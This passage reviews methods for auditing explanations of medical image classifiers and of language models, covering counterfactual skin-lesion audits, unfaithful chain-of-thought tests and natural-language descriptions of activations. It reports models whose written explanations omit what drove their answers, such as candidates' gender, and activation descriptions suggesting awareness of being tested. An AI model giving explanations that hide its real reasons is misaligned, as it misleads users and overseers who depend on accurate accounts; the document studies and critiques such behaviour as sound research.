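- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition.

None of the five did well on a set of images that they could not have seen in training.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a network called a generator to alter images. The generator G takes an image x and a target score c, and it has to meet three conditions. The altered image must look real to a second network that tries to spot fakes. The classifier f must give it roughly the target score. And if the generator alters an image and then receives the original score as its target, it should roughly restore the original:

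$$f(G(x,c))\approx c,\qquad G(G(x,c),f(x))\approx x$$

The last condition discourages unnecessary changes. (The generator actually works with ten ranges of scores instead of exact values.)

The researchers also fixed a weakness in the method they had adapted. In the earlier version, the second network compared each altered image with real images that had received the target score. This could push the generator to copy anything common in those images, even if the classifier did not use it. For example, if malignant lesions often appeared beside a ruler, the generator might add a ruler to the malignant version even though rulers did not affect the classifier's score. In the new method, the altered image only has to resemble real images in general, so there is much less pressure on the generator to add one.

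The COVID-19 audit had a similar problem. It included a network that learned to make X-rays from one class look like the other, and the network changed the lungs, markers and image edges. But it learned from the datasets rather than the classifiers, so it could also have changed features that the classifiers didn't use.

### Screening the pairs and describing the differences

The researchers kept a pair of altered images only if the classifier placed them on opposite sides of its decision threshold. Two dermatologists then looked for visible flaws, and either could exclude an image. To compare the five classifiers fairly, the researchers included a photograph only if its altered versions passed for all of them.

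The screening left 92 ordinary photographs from a collection of 889. The researchers also used 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin. The strict screening made the descriptions more reliable, but the results apply mainly to lesions that the generators could alter convincingly.

With five classifiers, the 192 images produced 960 pairs. The same two dermatologists reviewed the pairs independently and in random order, with pairs from different classifiers mixed together. They didn't know which image in a pair the classifier had classified as malignant. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the features that differed and noted which image showed more of each.

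For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The researchers then grouped similar phrases, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, they gave the dermatologists a list of these attributes, but the dermatologists could still type in anything that wasn't on the list.

To score an attribute, the researchers counted how often the dermatologists noted it. They gave it a direction only if it was stronger in one kind of image at least twice as often as in the other. Some of the main results were:

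| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Depended on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in melanoma guidelines |
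| Hair on nearby skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs | Doubtful |
| Pinker skin around the lesion | Depended on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker skin around the lesion | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Could reflect lighting or skin tone |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. But the counts don't measure how strongly each attribute affects a prediction. Reviewers could miss a subtle change that moves the score a lot and notice an obvious one that has little effect.

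The dermatologists agreed with Scanoma most often about which image looked more like melanoma, but other classifiers were more accurate, so the classifier that experts agree with most isn't necessarily the best at detecting cancer.

The brown spots show the opposite risk, that experts will dismiss a useful feature. DeGrave and colleagues listed the spots among the attributes of debatable relevance. The dissertation also cites a study that found sun-damaged skin more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. The spots may therefore be real evidence when a classifier treats them as a sign of melanoma, but probably not when it treats them as a sign of a harmless lesion.

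### Testing the pink tint

The dermatologists' notes suggested that several classifiers responded to how pink an image was. Software can change colour, unlike most attributes, without changing anything else, so the researchers could test this directly. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a format that stores colour separately from lightness, shifted the colour by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. They repeated this with shifts of the same size towards colours all around the colour wheel, so that shifts towards green or blue served as a comparison.

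Making an image pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, matching the directions in the dermatologists' notes. This is good evidence because the colour shift didn't depend on the generators or on anyone's judgment of the altered images. The result also supports the dermatologists' impression that the pinkness often affected the whole image, as a change in lighting would.

Shifting many images can make the test look stronger than it is, because five classifiers give at most five directions to match. The sizes of the effects also didn't follow how often the dermatologists mentioned a pink tint. They mentioned it most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 per cent of its pairs, but DeepDerm had the largest average change in score, a fall of 0.17.

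### What the skin audit couldn't test

The researchers couldn't repeat this test for most of the attributes. For example, they had no reliable way to add an atypical pigment network without also changing the lesion's colour or shape. For those attributes, the evidence is that the generator changed them while changing the prediction. This is weaker evidence than a direct test would give, because the generator usually changed several attributes together and one of them might have caused most of the change in the prediction.

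They tried to separate the effect of lighting from that of skin tone by changing the images' brightness, but DeGrave reports that the conclusions varied considerably with the method used to change it. The 2023 preprint had presented the darker skin in the malignant images as a clue to why such classifiers do worse on patients with dark skin. The later version rightly leaves the cause open, since the result depends on the method.

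The audit is also limited to features that dermatologists can see and describe. Models can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task eye doctors find very hard, so some features models use may have no medical name. The generator might alter such a feature in every pair without either dermatologist mentioning it.

### A checklist for pathologists

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, gave their experts a fixed list of features instead. They audited classifiers that read microscope images of tumours, including one that predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. Their software changed each image step by step until the classifier would put it in the opposite class. Three pathologists then ticked the listed features they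 saw in the original and in the final version.

A checklist lets researchers measure how much experts agree on each feature, and it can show that a feature did not change. In some of the lung cancer images, signs of squamous cell carcinoma were still visible after the classifier had changed its prediction to adenocarcinoma, the other type. The researchers suggest that the classifier may give more weight to other features. A free description that didn't mention those signs would be harder to interpret, because the expert might not have thought to comment on them.

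Some details of the survey made it easier to confirm what the researchers expected. The original was always on the left and the altered version on the right, whereas the skin audit randomised the order. A feature also counted as present if any of the three pathologists ticked it. If each pathologist wrongly ticked a feature 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 27 per cent of the time.

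The altered images also changed colour in ways that reflected how different hospitals had stained their samples. To find out how much this mattered, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original tissue and the new stain, and one with the new tissue and the original stain. They then split the change in the score s as a Shapley value would, by averaging the effect of the stain over the two orders in which the stain and the tissue could change:

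$$\phi_{\text{stain}}=\tfrac12\bigl[s(x_{\text{new stain}})-s(x)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[s(x_{\text{both new}})-s(x_{\text{new tissue}})\bigr]$$

For changes towards microsatellite instability, the tissue had a much larger median effect (7.4 in log odds) than the stain (1.1), although software can't separate the two perfectly.

They also ran three independent classifiers on the altered images, and the outputs of all three shifted in the intended direction. This suggests that the effect of the changes was not specific to the audited model. But the researchers had trained the other classifiers on the same patients, so all of the models could have learned the same shortcut.

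### Adding a disease to an X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) started from the feature instead of the prediction. Their software takes a normal chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as to add a lung mass, and redraws the X-ray with that disease. They then measured how existing models' predictions changed for the added disease and for others. A model that recognises each disease separately should raise its score for the lung mass and barely change its score for a hernia.

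This method is closer to the marker swap than to the skin audit because the software doesn't use the audited model when it redraws an X-ray. The auditor chooses the change in advance and can be surprised by the result. But the method can't reveal a shortcut that the auditor hasn't thought of.

When the software added one disease, all four models tested also changed their predictions for diseases it had not been asked to add. Ark+ did this least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another.

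That conclusion depends on the software adding only what it was told to add. Two radiologists checked 800 altered X-rays without seeing the instructions. They found 93 per cent realistic, and for six of the eight conditions the requested disease was present 89 to 99 per cent of the time. The researchers dropped the other two conditions. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50 per cent of the X-rays for most conditions other than an enlarged heart, and in 92 per cent of those with fluid in the lungs, so a model that predicts an enlarged heart in these X-rays may be right. Unrequested additions can't easily explain the changed predictions for hernias, because the radiologists rarely saw conditions medically unrelated to the requested one.

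Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the software may also make changes that radiologists can't see but a model responds to. A useful control would be to have the software redraw the X-ray without adding a disease. If the scores still rose, the redrawing itself would be partly responsible.

The researchers also trained a new model on a mixture of real and altered X-rays. It did better than a comparable model on real X-rays from Stanford Hospital, which neither model had trained on. For fluid in the lungs, its AUC was 0.762, compared with 0.702 for the other model. But every altered X-ray in its training data had exactly one disease, so it learned a different shortcut and tended to miss one disease when another was present.

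### Free description or a checklist

Free description is better for finding problems nobody expected. A checklist of recognised signs of melanoma would not have included a pink tint or hair on nearby skin. In the pathology study, the researchers noticed the change in stain by looking at the images, but needed a separate analysis to measure it.

Checklists are better for measuring a feature once someone suspects it. Every expert answers the same question about every image, so the auditor can compare experts and count the cases where nothing changed. But a checklist can also prompt an expert to see a feature that isn't there.

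The skin audit's approach is the best one to follow, starting with free description and then building a list from the answers. Its one weakness is that the two dermatologists also agreed on how to group their own phrases. A third person could do the grouping without knowing which classifier or prediction each phrase came from. The auditor could also list a few features that almost certainly didn't change, to see how often experts tick them anyway.

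### A combined protocol

The following order takes the strongest parts of each audit and adds some controls that they lacked or used only partly:

| Step | What to record | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the model on data from another source | Performance on both sources and how they differ | Nothing, because a fall doesn't identify the cause |
| 2. List the features that should matter and any suspected shortcuts | The expected direction of each, and what result would refute it | Nothing yet |
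| 3. Explain a random sample of cases from every class | How the auditor chose the cases, and the baseline or generator | An equally suitable baseline or a retrained generator points to different features |
| 4. Screen any altered inputs | How many fail, and why | Few pass, so the explanation may not apply to ordinary cases |
| 5. Have experts describe the results separately and blind | Each expert's own words, before any discussion | They report the feature as often in dummy pairs |
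| 6. Turn each finding into a prediction | The feature, direction, control and number of cases | The finding is too vague to predict anything |
| 7. Change that feature alone in new cases, with matched controls | Every result, including the failures | The score moves the wrong way, or no further than with the controls |
| 8. Change features that the explanation leaves out | The size of each effect | Some matter as much as the features it names |
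| 9. Repeat step 7 with another way of making the change | Both sets of results | The effect disappears or reverses |

A dummy pair in step 5 is two images that the generator redrew without trying to change the prediction. If experts report a pinker background in 30 per cent of the real pairs and 28 per cent of the dummy pairs, their notes are no evidence that the classifier uses background colour.

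Screening in step 4 should test whether experts can tell the altered images from real ones. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, asked specialists to pick out the generated image from a group that also contained real ones. They couldn't do this for photographs of the retina, but they did better than chance on cross-sectional scans, even though the generated scans looked realistic. An auditor who only asked whether each scan looked real could have missed the difference.

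The auditor should judge the explanation separately from the model. The marker swap changed the COVID-19 scores, which supported the saliency maps but counted against the model. If the scores had not changed, the maps would have been in doubt, and the model could still have been using some other shortcut.

Some findings will never get past step 6, because nobody can change the feature by itself. The report should list these separately from the ones that passed a direct test. In the skin audit, the pink tint would go in the tested group and the atypical pigment network in the untested one, even though dermatologists find the pigment network far more convincing.

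The full protocol takes a lot of time and computing for images. The skin audit needed ten generators, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. Each dermatologist needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours for all 960. Tables take much less work to audit, because the auditor can change a column directly. The lender could skip the generators and the screening for visual flaws, and would mainly have to check that each altered applicant could exist.

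## Checking explanations that language models write or that are read from their internals

When a language model explains its answers in ordinary prose, the explanation has no attributions, so an auditor can't rank the reasons by size or work out what change in the answer each one implies. The explanation is also fluent, because language models learn to produce text that reads like human writing, so a reader who finds it convincing has shown only that it is plausible.

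In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations often mentioned the candidates' skills and ages but never their genders. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, so a recruiter who read any one of them would have had no reason to object.

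Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trained simple linear classifiers on the kinds of text that the language model DeepSeek-R1 was classifying, then checked whether its explanations mentioned the classifiers' most influential words. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the words that supported its answer and fewer that counted against it. Patil acknowledges that this comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, because the words came from the classifiers rather than from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on news articles was 84.75 per cent after the supporting words were deleted and 85.37 per cent after random deletions, so it could evidently classify the articles without the supporting words.

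### Causal concept faithfulness

Matton and colleagues test the language model itself. Their measure, causal concept faithfulness, takes five steps:

1. List the concepts in a question, meaning separate pieces of information such as the candidates' ages or genders.
2. Rewrite the question with one concept altered or removed and everything else the same, and do this for each concept.
3. Put every version to the model many times and measure how far its answers shift. This is the concept's causal effect.
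4. Count how often the model's explanations, for the original and the altered questions, credit the concept with influencing the answer.
5. Correlate the effects with the rates of credit.

For a question x and a concept C, the causal effect is the average over the altered values c′ of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here Y is the model's answer, and the KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero for identical ones. Swapping the nurses' genders gives

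$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42$$

Gender therefore has an effect of 0.42 and a rate of credit of zero.

Suppose the lender asks a language model to assess applicants and give reasons. The figures here are invented:

| Concept | Effect | Credited | Effect minus average | Credit minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.177 | −0.5 | −0.088 |
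| Missed payment | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.073 | 0.3 | −0.022 |
| Card use | 0.02 | 0.8 | −0.103 | 0.2 | −0.021 |

The products sum to −0.131. Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squares, 0.0473 and 0.38, gives the correlation:

$$r=\frac{-0.131}{\sqrt{0.0473\times 0.38}}\approx -0.98$$

The explanations mostly credit the two concepts that hardly affect the answer.

A high correlation can be misleading because it ignores the overall rate of credit. If the explanations credited the postcode 3 per cent of the time, the missed payment 0.5 per cent and card use 0.2 per cent, the correlation would be 1, although 97 per cent of them would leave out the postcode. With only two concepts, any correlation that exists is 1 or −1. An auditor should therefore read the pairs of numbers as well as the score. Matton and colleagues also consider finding out which concepts an explanation hides at least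 as important as scoring it.

Their medical test includes a real case much like the invented one. The question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks how to manage her condition in the long term. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, three of the concepts came out like this:

| Concept | Effect | Credited |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
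| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |

These three alone have a correlation of almost exactly −1. The published score for the question is −0.27, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.75 to 0.22, because it covers all the question's concepts and comes from a statistical model that pools information across questions. Matton and colleagues pool the information because 50 responses to each version give noisy estimates. The omission of mental status is still striking, but a report showing only these rows would exaggerate how unfaithful the explanations were.

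The scores for whole sets of questions are too imprecise to rank models. On 30 questions designed to elicit stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the interval for GPT-3.5 ran from 0.42 to 1.00. Individual questions are more informative. One described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The references had made them more cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations omitted this.

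When the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. Its explanations left out this kind of bias more often than those of GPT-4o, which more often left out the model's caution. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but its omissions were arguably more harmful.

Rewriting a concept also keeps the question readable, whereas deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model has seen, unless its developer trained it on masked text. But the method relies on a second language model, GPT-4o, which sometimes makes mistakes when listing the concepts, rewriting the questions and judging the explanations. Redundant information can also hide a concept's influence. If a candidate's name reveals their gender, changing only the pronouns may have no effect, making gender look irrelevant. Matton and colleagues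 acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

A developer can change an answer to fit an incomplete explanation, instead of correcting the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, September 2026) uses a second model to find the concepts that an explanation doesn't give as reasons for the answer and delete them from the question. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original. If the lender's model explained a refusal only by the missed payment and card use, it would have to decide again without the postcode.

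The first test used factual questions with a hint added, such as a remark that the user likes option B. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, two small open models, with the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the assistant. They compared removal with an instruction to ignore the user's opinion:

| Measure | Model | Untreated | Instruction | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint mentioned when it changed the answer | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1 |
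| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal concept faithfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Gain in predictability | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Removal always scores 1 on the first measure because it deletes every hint the explanation doesn't mention, so only mentioned hints can still change an answer. Much of the rise on the second measure also comes from the deletion itself. Each question had two concepts, the question itself and the hint, and the researchers calculated one correlation across all the questions. A deleted hint has almost no effect and gets almost no credit, so it falls where a faithful explanation would put it in that correlation.

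The third measure is a better test, because removal doesn't fix its value. It records how much an explanation helps another model predict the first model's answer to a related question:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The untreated explanations made the predictions worse, and removal made them somewhat better. However, the 95 per cent intervals for removal reach down to zero for both models, and the hint was known to have changed the answers to these questions.

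The second test used 100 of the stereotype questions. "Combined" means that the model also split each question into smaller ones and answered them separately. The figures are for causal concept faithfulness:

| Model | Untreated | Removal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

All the intervals overlap, and some extend past 1, the highest value a correlation can take. For Qwen3.5-27B, removal halved the number of influential concepts that the explanations left out, from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different concepts each time it answered, so each run deleted something different. The clearest gain was in predictability for Qwen3.5-9B, which rose from 0.006 untreated to 0.130 with the combined method. The intervals for these two values don't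 overlap, although Luo and colleagues describe the predictability intervals as overlapping.

Removing concepts does not address explanations that credit a concept that had no effect on the answer. It also treats concepts as independent, so the model could still infer a deleted postcode from an employer's address. The procedure is most useful to an auditor as a sufficiency test for written explanations. If the answer changes when only the credited concepts remain, the original explanation was incomplete. The auditor should first ask the model the original question several times, because the answer may also change by chance.

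### Tests on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one common test, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers insert a mistake into a step and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, they count the reasoning as unfaithful, assuming that a model whose answer depends on a written step will reason from that step even when it is wrong.

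The assumption can fail because a model may already know the fact stated in the step. Suppose a model writes that copper conducts electricity and concludes that a copper wire will complete a circuit. An auditor then changes the step to say that copper doesn't conduct. The model may ignore the false statement and give the same answer, even though that answer depends on its knowledge that copper conducts.

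In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the text. They train the model until it is less likely to produce one step of its reasoning, adjusting only a part of the network that seems to store facts. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. In the copper example, the model would lose the fact that copper conducts and might answer that the circuit stays broken.

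They compared the two tests on four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of questions where each test changed the answer, for two of the sets:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, unlearning | ARC-Challenge, mistake | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 39.6 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 64.4 | 31.1 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
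| Mistral-7B | 40.0 | 31.6 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1 | 27.6 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

Unlearning changed more answers than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that inserting mistakes may underestimate faithfulness, but that test measures whether the answer depends on the written text, while unlearning measures whether it depends on the knowledge that the text expresses. A model that works through a long sum in writing could pass the first test without having the intermediate results stored in its parameters, while a model that writes down information already stored there could pass only the second.

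Tutek and colleagues also used only questions that each model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. This restriction makes it more likely that the model used the same knowledge both times, but it excludes every question where writing out the reasoning changed the answer. Those are the cases where someone supervising the model would most want to know whether the text mattered.

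They reasonably describe their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness, since the unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the same answer, as with the redundant features A and B. But unlearning can also change answers by damaging the model. As a control, the researchers checked 20 other questions from the same set, and on average between 94.8 and 99.5 per cent of the answers stayed the same. Each chain had about five steps, and one changed answer was enough for the whole chain to count as faithful. If each unlearning leaves 97 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged, five independent ones have a 14 per cent chance of changing an unrelated answer at least once. This effect is too small to explain most of the results, but large enough to make the lower bound uncertain. A matched control would unlearn an equally long fact that is unrelated to the question.

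The study also found that how convincing people found a step was only weakly related to how much it mattered to the model. Participants rated how well steps from 100 questions supported the model's answer, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose unlearning had made the model more confident in its original answer.

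### Testing the tests

When two tests disagree, an auditor needs cases where the right verdict is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such cases by editing models, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in which it scores the faithful one higher.

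They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four kinds of task. No metric was significantly better than 0.50, their figure for guessing, on every task with both models. These are the results for written reasoning on simple facts:

| Metric | What it does | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
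| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which shouldn't change the answer | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.493 | 0.405 |

The filler-token test looks excellent on one model and worse than guessing on the other. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting text short produces off-distribution inputs, as blanking out pixels does. Paraphrasing, which keeps the text natural, was the most reliable. It scored above 0.50 in all eight comparisons, significantly so in five, but never above 0.609.

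Some of the results look worse than they are because a tie counts as a failure, and a metric with only two possible scores often gives both explanations the same one. Such a metric would get 0.25 by guessing, not 0.50. One metric that inserts random words into the question got 0.000 on every task, so it never scored the faithful explanation higher, but this doesn't mean it scored the unfaithful one higher. When the researchers replaced the two possible scores with the size of the change in the model's prediction, the mistake test's result on simple facts rose from 0.074 to 0.493.

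The edits were also unreliable for one task. Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies between capital cities. The labels for the analogies may therefore be wrong, so a high score on them, such as 0.939 for CC-SHAP on Gemma, means little. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. A metric that does well here could still fail to detect when a model leaves a hint or a candidate's gender out of its own explanation. Zaman and Srivastava did not test unlearning or causal concept faithfulness.

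In *SIFT* (October 2026), Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues tested whether detectors of unfaithful reasoning give consistent verdicts. Rewording a chain of thought, for example, shouldn't change the verdict on it. They applied changes of this kind to 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight families of models. Every existing detector they tested lost at least 0.15 in AUC on unfamiliar material. One that compares attributions fell from 0.77 to 0.48, no better than guessing, when the language changed.

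The researchers had predicted that such changes would cause most of the inconsistency, but over 80 per cent of it came from random variation between runs, so many verdicts would have changed without any rewording. Their own detector, also called SIFT, reads the model's internal states and can decline to judge. It scored 0.72 for consistency, against 0.67 for the best single run of another detector, but combining four runs raised the older detectors to 0.71. SIFT also declined to judge 51 per cent of cases. According to the abstract, SIFT reduces the inconsistency caused by the changes themselves, but in the paper's results that part is larger for SIFT (0.074) than for the detector that compares attributions (0.050).

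Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't favour SIFT. For an auditor, the lesson that is easier to apply is to run any detector several times and report how often the verdict changes. The paper also proves that a detector can't distinguish a faithful mechanism from an unfaithful one if both respond identically to interventions and the detector uses only those responses.

### Describing a model's activations in words

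A prose explanation can also come from inside a model. As a language model reads text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a copy of a model to describe one of these lists in English. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the first copy, the verbalizer, when the second, the reconstructor, gets close. For an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

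$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's public announcement, describes a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argued that this is the wrong standard. Its example is a description in two parts. The first identifies the activation by listing apologetic words that set it off, and the second describes what the activation does, claiming that the model is trying to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can already produce the right numbers from the first part, deleting the second does not lower the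 score. Replacing the second part with something false, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only if the new words move the reconstruction away from the original numbers, so the truth of the description does not directly affect the score.

The paper therefore requires a check that could refute the explanation, and gives an example from earlier work at Anthropic. Researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had still answered Austin, that would have been evidence against the explanation, which no reconstruction score could have provided.

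Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They say the training objective doesn't require a description to be related in meaning to the activation, and they advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. They also deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The October paper takes this as evidence that the score measures closeness instead of truth. The results were noisy, and they covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting one claim at a time can also understate the effect of a true claim that the description repeats elsewhere.

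The strongest evidence for the descriptions comes from interventions. In one experiment, a Claude model was completing a couplet, and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then dropped the rabbit and ended the line with words such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, even numbers would earn a reward according to the prompt, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect.

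These experiments partly meet the requirement because they could have failed. They show that the activations affect the answer roughly as the descriptions imply. But the October paper points out that the second result doesn't show that the model holds a belief about rewards, because the same change would also affect a stored instruction. An equally large edit to an unrelated part of the description would be a closer control than a random vector.

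The objection is strongest where nobody can observe the right answer. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure fell, as expected, when they made test scenarios more realistic, but it would fall too if the underlying state merely registered artificial wording. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. The method may therefore sometimes detect the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test is under way. An auditor could check for both problems with real requests that mention tests or use artificial wording. If the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested there as well, that would count against reading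 them as reports of a belief.

Two papers from earlier in 2026 propose changes relevant to the argument, though neither responds to it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained with the verbalizer. This can expose a private code between the verbalizer and its own reconstructor, but the paper explicitly leaves aside whether a description is true of the model's later computation. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training on reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their own models. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for fitting the whole range of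 activations it could refer to, and it limited the growth in unsupported details across three families of models. It still rewards a description for identifying activations, so testing a claim about what those activations do requires a separate intervention.

The October paper suggests printing the two kinds of claim in separate fields and marking every claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. It also suggests reporting the error rate for claims that readers can check against the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they can't check. The paper acknowledges that the second rate could be lower, because the verbalizer may make the two kinds of mistake at different rates.
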